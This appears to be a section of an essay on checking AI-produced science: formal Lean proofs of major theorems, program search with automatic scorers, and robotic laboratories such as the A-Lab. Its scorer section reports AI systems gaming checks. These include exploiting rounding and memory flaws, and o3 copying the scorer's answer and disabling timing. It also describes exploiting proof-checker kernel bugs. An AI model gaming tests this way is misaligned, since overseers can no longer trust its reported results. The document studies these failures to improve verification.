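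| Running code | Often seconds, but much longer for large software projects | Low for each run after someone has written good tests | Wrong programs can pass, and a model may learn to exploit gaps in the tests | Only the inputs and behaviour that the tests include |
| Laboratory experiment | Days to years | Usually high, with new materials and instrument time for each claim | Noise, faulty instruments and false auxiliary assumptions | The samples and conditions in the experiment |
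| Judgement | Seconds or minutes for a model, often weeks for an expert | Low for a model, high for an expert | Shared biases, and approval of answers that only sound right | Almost any claim, including its novelty and importance, but often without a direct test |

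## Checking AI results by formal proof and by running code

In an ordinary proof, a mathematician leaves out steps that she expects other specialists to fill in, and a referee decides whether the gaps are harmless. In a formal proof, the author, whether a person or an AI system, writes every step in a language with fixed rules, and software called a proof assistant checks each step. The most popular proof assistant among mathematicians is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while working at Microsoft.

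Until recently, writing formal proofs was too slow for most research. The formal proof of the theorem on the densest way to pack spheres took 20 person-years and about 500,000 lines, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. AI models can now translate proofs into formal language, which Hales calls autoformalisation. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The project had generated 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, more than twice the length of the sphere-packing proof each day.

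### How Lean checks a proof

For example, formalising the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even starts with defining "even". A number *n* is even if there is a whole number *k* with *n* = *k* + *k*. The formal statement is then that for all *m* and *n*, if *m* and *n* are even, so is *m* + *n*.

The proof may assume that *m* = *a* + *a* and *n* = *b* + *b*, and it has to supply a number that gives *m* + *n* when added to itself. It supplies *a* + *b*, which leaves one equation to establish:

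$$(a + a) + (b + b) = (a + b) + (a + b)$$

This follows from the laws that let us regroup and reorder a sum, which Lean users proved long ago.

Lean treats a statement as a type of data and a proof as an item of that type. The proof above is in effect a small program that takes *a* and *b* and returns *a* + *b*, along with evidence that it works. Lean therefore checks a proof by checking that it has the right type, much as an online form rejects a name typed into a date field.

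People rarely write out every step of a Lean proof. They use short commands, called tactics, that search for the steps and assemble the full proof. Lean then passes the proof to its kernel, a small program that checks each step against the rules. A faulty tactic or AI model can waste time, but it shouldn't get a false theorem accepted, because the kernel doesn't rely on either. Proofs can cite anything in Mathlib, a shared library that, according to Hales, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code.

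### What people still have to check

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, sets out what to ask before trusting such a proof, especially one that an AI system wrote. The first thing to ask is whether the formal statement matches the intended one. Xena gives this version of Fermat's Last Theorem, where the variables are natural numbers:

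$$\text{for all } a, b, c, n: \quad \text{if } n \ge 3, \text{ then } a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

The statement looks right, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone would notice this mistake quickly because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If someone had accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the statement would cover no numbers, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

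Some formal statements depend on too many definitions to check quickly. Xena mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions, and thought the best evidence that the statement was right was Axiom's proof of it. This is reasonable evidence, since a random mistake in a definition would probably make such a precise theorem false. It is weaker evidence against mistakes that make the theorem easier to prove.

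The next step is to compile the code by having Lean process every file. This can be hard for outsiders. Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile the Fermat proof, and succeeded only after Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Someone also has to check the axioms, the claims that a proof uses without proving them. Lean lets users add new ones, so a user could add the axiom that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and then "prove" this open conjecture in one line. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, which makes the trick easy to detect. The list also shows whether a proof relies on a computation run outside the kernel, in which case the reader has to trust the software that ran it as well as the kernel.

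The kernel can contain mistakes too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published what seemed to be a complete disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 if it is odd. He had made the disproof with AI assistance, and it exploited a bug in the kernel. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of the formal report, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a Tildes forum post that quotes them. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists three more such bugs that AI testing had found by September.

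A second kernel written by other people protects well against accidental errors but less well against deliberate ones. The second checker, nanoda, didn't have the July bug, but Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) notes that Kumar had shown how one proof could exploit both the Lean bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda. The calculation for independent verifiers applies when errors are accidental, because two checkers then rarely fail on the same proof, but not to a model that training has rewarded for passing both.

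None of these checks shows whether a theorem is new or worth proving. Lean accepts a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, just as it accepts a proof of a conjecture that has been open for a century.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. With **u** for the fluid's velocity, *p* for its pressure divided by its density, *ν* for its viscosity and **f** for any outside force, they are

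$$\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}}{\partial t} + (\mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla)\mathbf{u} = -\nabla p + \nu \nabla^2 \mathbf{u} + \mathbf{f}, \qquad \nabla \cdot \mathbf{u} = 0$$

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", reaching infinite speed after a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

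OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof by an internal AI system that blow-up can happen. Willison (2026), in a piece of the same title, quotes OpenAI's account of the work. On 1 September the company heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems and set its model to work on all the open ones. The agents (copies of the model working together) reached their answer about 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours producing and checking a Lean version of the proof.

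According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. OpenAI then put about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes, and they exchanged 2.7 million messages. Their solution is a vortex that tightens and spins faster and faster while its total energy stays finite. Viscosity normally smooths out such motion, but in this solution the effects that grow without limit cancel one another exactly.

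Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that the result covers statements C and D of the Clay problem. Clay asks for a proof of any one of four statements. Under A and B, a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth. Under C and D, a fluid can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on it. The proof therefore answers the prize question as Clay worded it, but many people would take the question to be whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force, and nobody yet knows whether it can.

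Early reports differed on how much anyone could check. On the day of the announcement, Stan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* that OpenAI had not published its proof, but OpenAI's page of the same date links to the written proof and the Lean code. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, but that it still had to survive further scrutiny. A month later, Hales included forced blow-up in his list of formally proved theorems, next to Fermat's Last Theorem.

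The dispute over credit was harder to settle. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems, with a lot of help from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. They published their own results, with Lean proofs, on the same day as OpenAI. The results included blow-up for the Euler equations with an outside force, and OpenAI said it recognised their priority on that problem.

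Buckmaster says OpenAI told him that it had started work on Navier–Stokes only after hearing about his project with Alpöge. He asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on drafts the two had put into its coding tool. He says OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data, but did not answer the question about training. He also alleged that the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for a competitor. Bubeck called the allegations false and inflammatory. A Lean file can't settle these disputes because it contains the logical steps of a proof but no record of where the ideas came from.

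### The 722 manuscripts

The mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October are a better test of how much formal checking can cover, because the company didn't present only its best result. Xena reports that around 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with Lean code, which would be about 325, but later gives the number as 290. In about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, so between 35% and 40% of all the manuscripts have a Lean version of their main result.

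One manuscript, for example, contains a claimed proof of an algebra conjecture open since 1960. Its Lean code proves one of the paper's corollaries, which Xena calls an impressive achievement but not the headline result. OpenAI never claimed otherwise and described such files only as code that accompanies the papers, but a reader could easily take "comes with Lean code" to mean that Lean had checked the main theorem.

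OpenAI has retracted three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, and none of the three had a Lean version. That is fewer than 1% of the manuscripts without Lean code, but the true error rate could be higher, because this figure counts only mistakes already found. For many of the formalised papers, nobody had systematically carried out Xena's checks by mid-November, though Xena's author saw no reason to expect failures.

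### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for *s* greater than 1 is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \dots$$

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. This matters because the zeros control how evenly the primes are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula estimates about 78,630. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error in counting the primes below a given number never grows much faster than the square root of that number.

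Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge started from the work of Sergei Stepanov, who proved an analogue of the Riemann Hypothesis in an easier setting in 1969. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a chain of transformations that could replace it, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, nearly seven times as much as in Mathlib. He didn't publish the machine-written draft, which is more than 250,000 pages long.

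Reports from late November disagree about how far outsiders had checked the proof, mainly because its status changed within a day. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* described the proof on 20 November as unverified, with an independent check still running, and Hindustan Times expected a review to take weeks. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" that the proof was correct.

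Their confidence rests on all four of Xena's tests. The formal statement was in Mathlib before Alpöge's proof, so he couldn't have adjusted it to suit the proof, and experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem matched that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming that ordinary set theory is sound. The checkers worked on an exported copy that contained only the proof, so malicious code in the original files couldn't have interfered with them.

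The results from different checkers are much better evidence than the dozens of successful compilations, just as ICARUS's measurement was better evidence than OPERA's repeat with the same clock. Compiling the same files again with the same software mostly guards against a broken computer or a damaged download.

Two mathematicians have also published on the proof. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. He also confirmed that Alpöge had proved a more general version for a family of related functions, called Dirichlet L-functions, but not for every function to which mathematicians hope to extend the result. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found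 no errors.

On 22 November the Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved. Before it considers a prize, it requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Verification by formal proof took about a day, but recognition will take much longer.

### What an unread proof adds

These cases separate the standards of progress more clearly than the atomic theories did. By the truthlikeness standard, the Riemann proof changed little, because most number theorists already expected the hypothesis to be true. The proof could raise the estimate of someone who was 95% sure by only five percentage points. A mathematician who had no idea whether a forced fluid could blow up would have learnt much more from OpenAI's result.

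By Bird's standard, the Riemann proof is one of the largest single advances in the history of mathematics. Large parts of number theory consist of theorems that depend on the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Wherever the version that Alpöge proved is enough, those theorems now hold unconditionally. People can know a theorem even if nobody has read its proof, because Bird requires only a true belief with adequate justification. We routinely accept that people know what they learn from a well-tested instrument, and the tests of the Lean checkers seem at least as good as the calibration of most instruments.

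Dellsén's standard gives a less favourable result. Alpöge admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out, and that his description of them may make no sense. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes his remark that he presented a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it. Someone who understands an explanation should be able to say what would happen if things were different. A function that Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described in 1936 provides a good test of this. It resembles the zeta function in many ways but has zeros off the line, so the argument must break down somewhere for it, and someone who understands the proof should be able to say where.

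OpenAI's proof is better in this respect because it came with a written version and a mechanism that physicists can picture. But knowing that a particular force makes a particular vortex blow up doesn't explain how real fluids behave without that force.

### Proof digestion

The mathematician Terence Tao uses the term "proof digestion" for the work that remains after someone has found a proof and checked it. Mathematicians have to identify the main idea, remove what isn't needed, connect the argument to what they already know and explain it to others. People who find a proof themselves do much of this along the way, because it is hard to find a long argument without understanding most of it. AI systems can now find proofs without anyone doing this work, so a field may accumulate correct proofs faster than anyone can learn from them.

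Mathematicians have barely begun to digest the Riemann proof. Rubinstein has released a draft that explains some of the methods, and Alpöge says he intends to understand the argument and write it up properly. Software can help with the mechanical part of this work, such as shortening the proof. Hales mentions an AI-written proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions that came to about 500,000 lines and later shrank to about 200,000. A developer could reward a model for such cuts, since Lean can confirm that the shorter proof still works. But the shortest version of a proof is often harder to read than a longer one, and no automatic check can determine whether a reader has understood it.

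Large-scale formalisation also risks producing poor material faster than people can repair it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) describe mathematicians' reactions to OpenAI's October release as ranging from excitement to frustration. They support formalising mathematics on a large scale but warn that doing it carelessly could cause lasting damage. The worry seems justified especially for definitions, because thousands of later theorems may depend on a faulty one, whereas a clumsy proof affects only people who want to read it.

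### Formal proof outside mathematics

Some researchers want to extend the method to other sciences. In *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026) had AI agents propose the assumptions behind an argument, asked a person to approve or reject them, and used Lean to check everything that followed. They tried this on four small tasks, such as predicting how a cup of coffee cools. Two agents based on different models each got acceptable answers on all four. The person had to read at most 97 lines of assumptions and conclusions, while Lean checked proofs of up to 428 lines.

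Lean could certify calculations that give two different answers to the first task, because it can't check which interpretation of the problem is right. Someone draws ten balls from a box of 50, and all ten are black. Across similar boxes, the share of black balls averages 75%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The task is to find the probability that the next ball is black. Suppose the shares follow a beta distribution, a common choice for unknown proportions. If the standard deviation describes the rate at which a factory puts black balls into boxes, the probability is 84%. If it describes the actual contents of the boxes, and we adjust the rate's distribution to match, the probability is about 82%.

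Duhem's problem remains in a formal language, because Lean can check whether a prediction follows from a theory and its auxiliary assumptions, but not whether those assumptions are true. Medvedev and colleagues accept this, so they keep a person in the process. Their approach makes the assumptions explicit, so it would help most where a doubtful one is hidden in a long argument. Their four textbook-sized tasks don't show whether people would notice a bad assumption among hundreds.

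### Searching for programs with an automatic scorer

Many useful checks don't need a proof assistant, because a developer can run a program and measure how well it does. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in *Nature* in December 2023, used such measurements to search for new mathematics. A person first writes a scorer, which gives any candidate program a number. A language model is then given some of the best programs so far and writes a variation on them. The system runs and scores the new program and, if it does well, adds it to the collection used in the next round. The model never changes, and improvements accumulate in the collection, so most of the model's attempts can be useless without harming the search.

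FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. Imagine points with eight coordinates, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. Three different points *x*, *y* and *z* lie on a line if their coordinates add up to a multiple of three in every position:

$$x_i + y_i + z_i \equiv 0 \pmod 3 \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, 8$$

A cap set is a collection of points with no three on a line. The largest one mathematicians had found in eight dimensions contained 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a computer can quickly verify the result by checking, for all 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs, that the third point is not in the set. This check doesn't show that 512 is the maximum, which would require a proof that every larger collection has three points on a line.

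The programs were also short enough to read. The model had written a rule for deciding which point to add next, rather than a list of 512 points. In some of FunSearch's programs, the researchers found symmetries they hadn't known about, and they used them to improve a related result. This small case of digestion was possible because the search produced a few lines of code rather than several million.

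AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies the same loop to whole programs. Its best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (tables) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The obvious method needs 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, needs 49. The saving grows with larger matrices, because each entry can itself be a matrix. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices takes five nested applications of the method and (48/49)⁵, or about 90%, of the multiplications that Strassen's method needs.

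Anyone can check the 48-multiplication method by multiplying out its formulas, but establishing whether it was new took more care. Abraham Waksman's 1970 method needed only 46 multiplications, but it works only if the order of multiplication makes no difference. That is true of numbers but not of matrices, so people can't apply his method to matrices whose entries are themselves matrices. The scorer could not account for such earlier work. Open-source systems such as OpenEvolve and Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve have since copied the loop, and in each, whoever writes the scorer decides what counts as an improvement.

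### When the scorer is wrong

A search of this kind finds mistakes in the scorer as readily as it finds good programs. Tao and three colleagues saw this when they tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in 2025. One problem was to find a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four other corners. Because computers usually store distances with small rounding errors, the scorer accepted distances that were equal to a high precision. AlphaEvolve put many corners in almost the same place, so the scorer counted their different distances as equal. Tao recommended exact arithmetic, or a scorer that always uses the worst case for rounding errors, and said that designing scorers without such loopholes took considerable effort.

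In February 2025 Sakana AI announced a system that rewrites programs for graphics chips, and reported that some of them ran 10 to 100 times faster. The company had made the code public, so people with no stake in the result could test it. They found that one program was about three times slower. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in how the scorer handled memory, and that this flaw let programs avoid the check for correct answers.

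Some models interfere with the scorer more directly. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had done this when asked to make a program run as fast as possible. The model wrote code that searched the running software for the answer the scorer had already calculated, returned that answer and disabled part of the timing. METR found some kind of cheating in about 30% of o3's attempts at one set of research tasks, but in fewer than 1% of its attempts at a broader set. It suggested that the rates differed because o3 could read the whole scoring program in the first set. Hiding the scoring program may therefore reduce cheating, but a model can still find a loophole by trial and error.

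Developers can sometimes replace tests with a formal proof that a program is right for every input. Lean was originally a tool for checking software, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The developer has to define exactly what "right" means. Suppose she wants a program to sort a list of names, but requires only that the output be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. She also has to require that the output contain the same names as the input. To check that the program is fast, she will usually still need a timer, preferably one that runs where the program can't reach it.

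## Checking AI hypotheses by laboratory experiment

To find out what a yeast gene does, a person or a machine has to grow the yeast, because a proof assistant or scoring program cannot determine the gene's function. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and machines carry them out, so the software can use each result to correct the next hypothesis without waiting for a person.

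### Adam and Genesis

In 2009 Ross King and his colleagues described an early laboratory of this kind, the robot scientist Adam. Biologists knew that baker's yeast carries out certain chemical reactions, but not which genes encode the enzymes responsible. Adam looked for these genes in a loop of six steps:

1. It formed the hypothesis that a particular gene encodes a particular class of enzyme, after comparing yeast genes with genes of known function in other organisms.
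2. It chose an experiment by picking a strain of yeast that lacks the gene, and nutrients that should make the loss noticeable.
3. Its robots grew that strain alongside normal yeast.
4. Its instruments measured how cloudy the cultures became, which shows how fast yeast is growing.
5. Its software interpreted the measurements by working out whether the strains differed by more than chance would explain.
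6. It revised its estimate of what the gene does and used this to choose the next experiment.

*The Use of AI-Robotic Systems for Scientific Discovery* (Gower, Korovin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example hypothesis that the gene YER152C encodes an enzyme of class 2.6.1.39. All of Adam's hypotheses had this form. Its designers also left many known facts about yeast out of its model so that it would propose only hypotheses its equipment could test.

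Adam tested 20 hypotheses. At the usual 5% threshold, about one would have passed by chance if all 20 had been false, but 12 with no earlier support passed. King's team then checked some of the results by hand, purifying proteins and measuring whether they catalysed the predicted reaction. This was a better check than growing more yeast, because a strain can grow slowly for many reasons. The team also searched the literature and found that six of the 20 hypotheses already had strong support, which Adam's database had missed. Those six were a check on Adam's method rather than discoveries, because Adam had reached answers that people already had good reason to accept.

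In *Automating the Practice of Science* (2024), Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues call Adam the first fully automated machine to discover new scientific knowledge. That seems fair for the loop itself, though people chose the question, built the model of yeast and confirmed the answers. They also warn about the second step, choosing the experiment. In some simulation studies, researchers learned more from experiments picked at random than from those picked using a theory, which can happen when the theory is wrong. Software that chooses experiments also searches only the types that somebody has defined in advance.

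Adam's successor, Genesis, is designed to control 1,000 tiny bioreactors at once, using a logical model of yeast called LGEM+. It can grow far more cultures than Adam could, but biologists would still want a different kind of measurement, such as King's tests on purified proteins, before accepting conclusions drawn from the cultures.

### The A-Lab's 41 materials

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted over 17 days. Calculations had predicted that all 58 would be stable or nearly stable.

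For each target, one model proposed up to five recipes by analogy with published ones, and another proposed a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and took an X-ray measurement of the product. If the software estimated that the target made up less than half of the product, another program used the failed attempts to suggest a better recipe. For example, one calcium iron phosphate formed poorly because the powders first turned into two very stable compounds, which had little tendency to react further. The program found a route that avoided those compounds and raised the yield by about 70%.

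The whole loop depended on reading the X-ray patterns correctly. A crystal reflects X-rays strongly only at certain angles, which depend on how its atoms are arranged, so the pattern of peaks can be used to identify the compound. A powder that contains several compounds produces overlapping patterns. The A-Lab's software guessed which compounds were present and then applied Rietveld refinement, which calculates the pattern a proposed structure would give and adjusts the structure to fit the measured pattern as closely as possible. But a good fit doesn't rule out another structure that fits equally well.

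*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the patterns and concluded that none of the materials was new. The A-Lab's team had also counted two compounds obtained by regrinding and reheating samples by hand. One was Mg₃NiO₄, in which magnesium and nickel atoms were supposed to occupy separate, regular positions. Chemists had long known magnesium–nickel oxides in which the two metals are scattered at random over the same positions. The regular version should produce an extra peak at about 21°, but the measured pattern had no such peak.

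The spacing of the atoms supports the same conclusion. The repeating unit of the crystal is 4.214 ångströms wide in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The width in a random mixture should lie proportionally between them, so for three parts magnesium to one part nickel it should be

$$0.75 \times 4.214 + 0.25 \times 4.172 \approx 4.203 \text{ ångströms}$$

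The A-Lab's own figure was 4.203. Its powders had combined in the intended proportions, but the product was an ordinary mixture.

In other cases the X-ray pattern couldn't show whether the lab had made the predicted material. The predicted version of one A-Lab product, a lead–tin–antimony oxide, gives almost exactly the same pattern as a disordered version that chemists reported in the 1980s. A good fit therefore can't favour either version, just as the phases of Venus couldn't favour Copernicus's model over Tycho's.

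Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 cases where the A-Lab's team had claimed that most of the product was the target:

| Problem | Cases, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| No evidence that the atoms were ordered as predicted, and a known disordered version existed | 24 |
| The calculated pattern fitted the measurement very badly | 18 |
| The team had fitted a different structure from the one it predicted | 8 |
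| The compound was correctly identified but already known | 3 |

They had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they don't claim their own fits are definitive. But the largest category doesn't depend much on the quality of the fits, because the A-Lab's team needed to provide evidence of ordering and hadn't.

*Nature* later published an *Author Correction* in which Szymanski and colleagues say they had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because the training data had included it by mistake. They then reanalysed the other 40 by hand, confirming 36 and finding four inconclusive, and reviewers checked this work. The paper is now called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* and reports 36 successes out of 57. An archived copy still has a summary line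 about 41 novel compounds.

The correction doesn't fully answer the critics, because the corrected paper counts a compound as a success even if its atoms are partly disordered. By that definition, the A-Lab's Mg₃NiO₄ can count as a success even if Leeman and colleagues are right that it is a known kind of material. The remaining claim, that a robotic laboratory can make most of the compounds on a list, is useful but much less surprising than the original.

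### The step that failed

The A-Lab's robots seem to have worked well. The loop failed mainly at interpretation, because the software looked for evidence of the target material and didn't adequately test whether known compounds could explain the diffraction pattern. The database of predicted materials made this failure more likely. It represents every compound as having an ordered atomic arrangement, so many of its "new" materials were probably ordered versions of known disordered compounds. The loop also didn't properly check novelty. The team treated a material as new if it was missing from one large database of known crystals, but that database lacks many known compounds.

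The revision step couldn't correct these errors because the A-Lab stopped working on a target as soon as its software reported a high enough yield. Each false acceptance therefore ended the search that might have exposed the mistake. A false rejection would only have led the lab to try another recipe.

Chemists can improve the interpretation by using software to compare rival explanations. *Dara* (2025) presents a program that compares several possible identifications of the same sample from its X-ray pattern. If two structures give the same pattern, though, no program can tell them apart from the X-rays alone, and someone has to make a different measurement.

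### Hypotheses from language models

Several recent systems use language models to propose what a laboratory should test. Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, consists of several copies of a model that propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. Robin, which the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse announced in May 2025, also analyses the laboratory's results and suggests the next experiment. Its successor Kosmos, from November 2025, spends up to 12 hours reading papers and analysing data that scientists give it, but runs no new experiments.

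Other models direct machines more closely. At MIT, a system called CRESt plans tests of catalysts and runs them with robotic equipment. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory owned by Ginkgo Bioworks and reported the results in February 2026. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude has designed proteins that should stick to chosen targets, a common early step in developing a drug.

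| System | What was tested | How many | Who confirmed it | Was it new? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI co-scientist | Existing drugs against leukaemia cells | A few that experts picked from its suggestions | Collaborating laboratories | Partly: some drugs already had support, but one called KIRA6 apparently didn't |
| AI co-scientist | How certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria | Its top-ranked answer | A team at Imperial College London, before it asked the question | No, though the team hadn't published its answer |
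| Robin | Drugs for dry macular degeneration, a cause of blindness, on retinal cells | About ten in the first of two rounds | FutureHouse's own scientists | Apparently, for the drug ripasudil, though others had studied similar drugs for another form of the disease |
| Kosmos | Statements in its reports | 102 | Outside scientists, who judged 79% accurate | Three of seven highlighted findings matched work people had already done |
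| CRESt | Catalysts for a fuel cell | Over 900 mixtures | The same team, in a working fuel cell | Yes, a catalyst made of eight elements |
| GPT-5 | Recipes for making a protein without living cells | Over 36,000 | OpenAI and Ginkgo | A cheaper recipe, not a new principle |
| Claude | Proteins designed to bind to 15 targets | 22–35% of designs bound, with success on 14 targets | Anthropic reports the results | New designs for a familiar task |

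The Imperial College case is a good test of whether a model can reach the right hypothesis. The system couldn't have copied the unpublished answer, although a 2023 paper by the same team contained an important part of it. But the team recognised the answer as correct only because it had spent years on the experiments, so the case doesn't show that a model can make such experiments unnecessary.

Kosmos, like the A-Lab, was weakest at interpreting evidence. Its statements were accurate about 86% of the time when they concerned data analysis, 82% when they concerned the literature, and only 58% when they combined evidence into an interpretation. CRESt and GPT-5 had an easier problem because they were trying to improve a quantity that an instrument could measure. A mistaken theory of why a catalyst works wouldn't make the measured power of a fuel cell wrong. A laboratory can therefore automate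 the search for a better recipe more reliably than the search for an explanation.

Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, note that people chose the problems and carried out the experiments in the cases where laboratories confirmed hypotheses from language-model systems. They found no verified case by July 2026 of an AI agent making a genuinely novel discovery and confirming it experimentally from start to finish. This seems to contradict Musslick and colleagues' description of Adam. Both can be right if matching a gene to an enzyme is too small a discovery to count, or if the tests King's team did by hand mean that Adam didn't confirm its own results. Either way, Adam arguably closed more of the loop in 2009 than Robin did in 2025, but on a much narrower question.

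### Anthropic's enzyme system

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system contains a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. A repeating pattern of DNA next to the enzyme's gene resembles a feature of CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for editing genes.

Anthropic's scientists gave the model five examples of such enzymes and asked for interesting new ones. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent then found the repeats and filed a report for people to review. The agents also found data from a 2022 experiment showing that infected microbes make a lot of RNA from these repeats. Anthropic's scientists did some laboratory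 tests, but they haven't established what the system does or shown that it can edit genes.

Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he first came across the enzymes in 2022 and is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them. His group had noticed the repeats more than a year before the announcement and had analysed the same 2022 data. The group hadn't published its findings, but Mestre had shared with Claude drafts of his dissertation and a paper. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer, confirmed that many people in the field knew about the systems.

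Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* adds that Anthropic had acknowledged that earlier research identified the enzyme, and had claimed only to have recognised the system around it. Mestre says he can't show that his work reached the model. He thinks a more likely explanation is that Anthropic's scientists contributed more knowledge and direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests.

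Nobody in the dispute seems to doubt that the repeats exist. Apparently they had not been published, but Mestre's group already knew of them, so Anthropic can claim at most an independent rediscovery. If the agents worked without Mestre's findings, two groups have separately judged the pattern to be meaningful, but if the model had learnt it from his drafts, the second judgement adds almost no evidence. Anthropic could help to settle which happened by publishing the exact prompts and the agents' full records, including the reports on other candidates. Readers would also need those records to see how many promising patterns turned out to be nothing, and so to estimate how reliable the search was.

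### The measurements behind AlphaFold

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, often in minutes, whereas measuring a shape can take months or years. But it relies on earlier experiments, and Michael Nielsen told Dwarkesh Patel that AlphaFold is principally a story about collecting data. For decades, researchers had worked out protein structures by scattering X-rays from crystals, by magnetic resonance and by imaging frozen samples with electron microscopes, and had deposited the results in the public Protein Data Bank. AlphaFold's developers fitted a model to these structures at a tiny fraction of the total cost.

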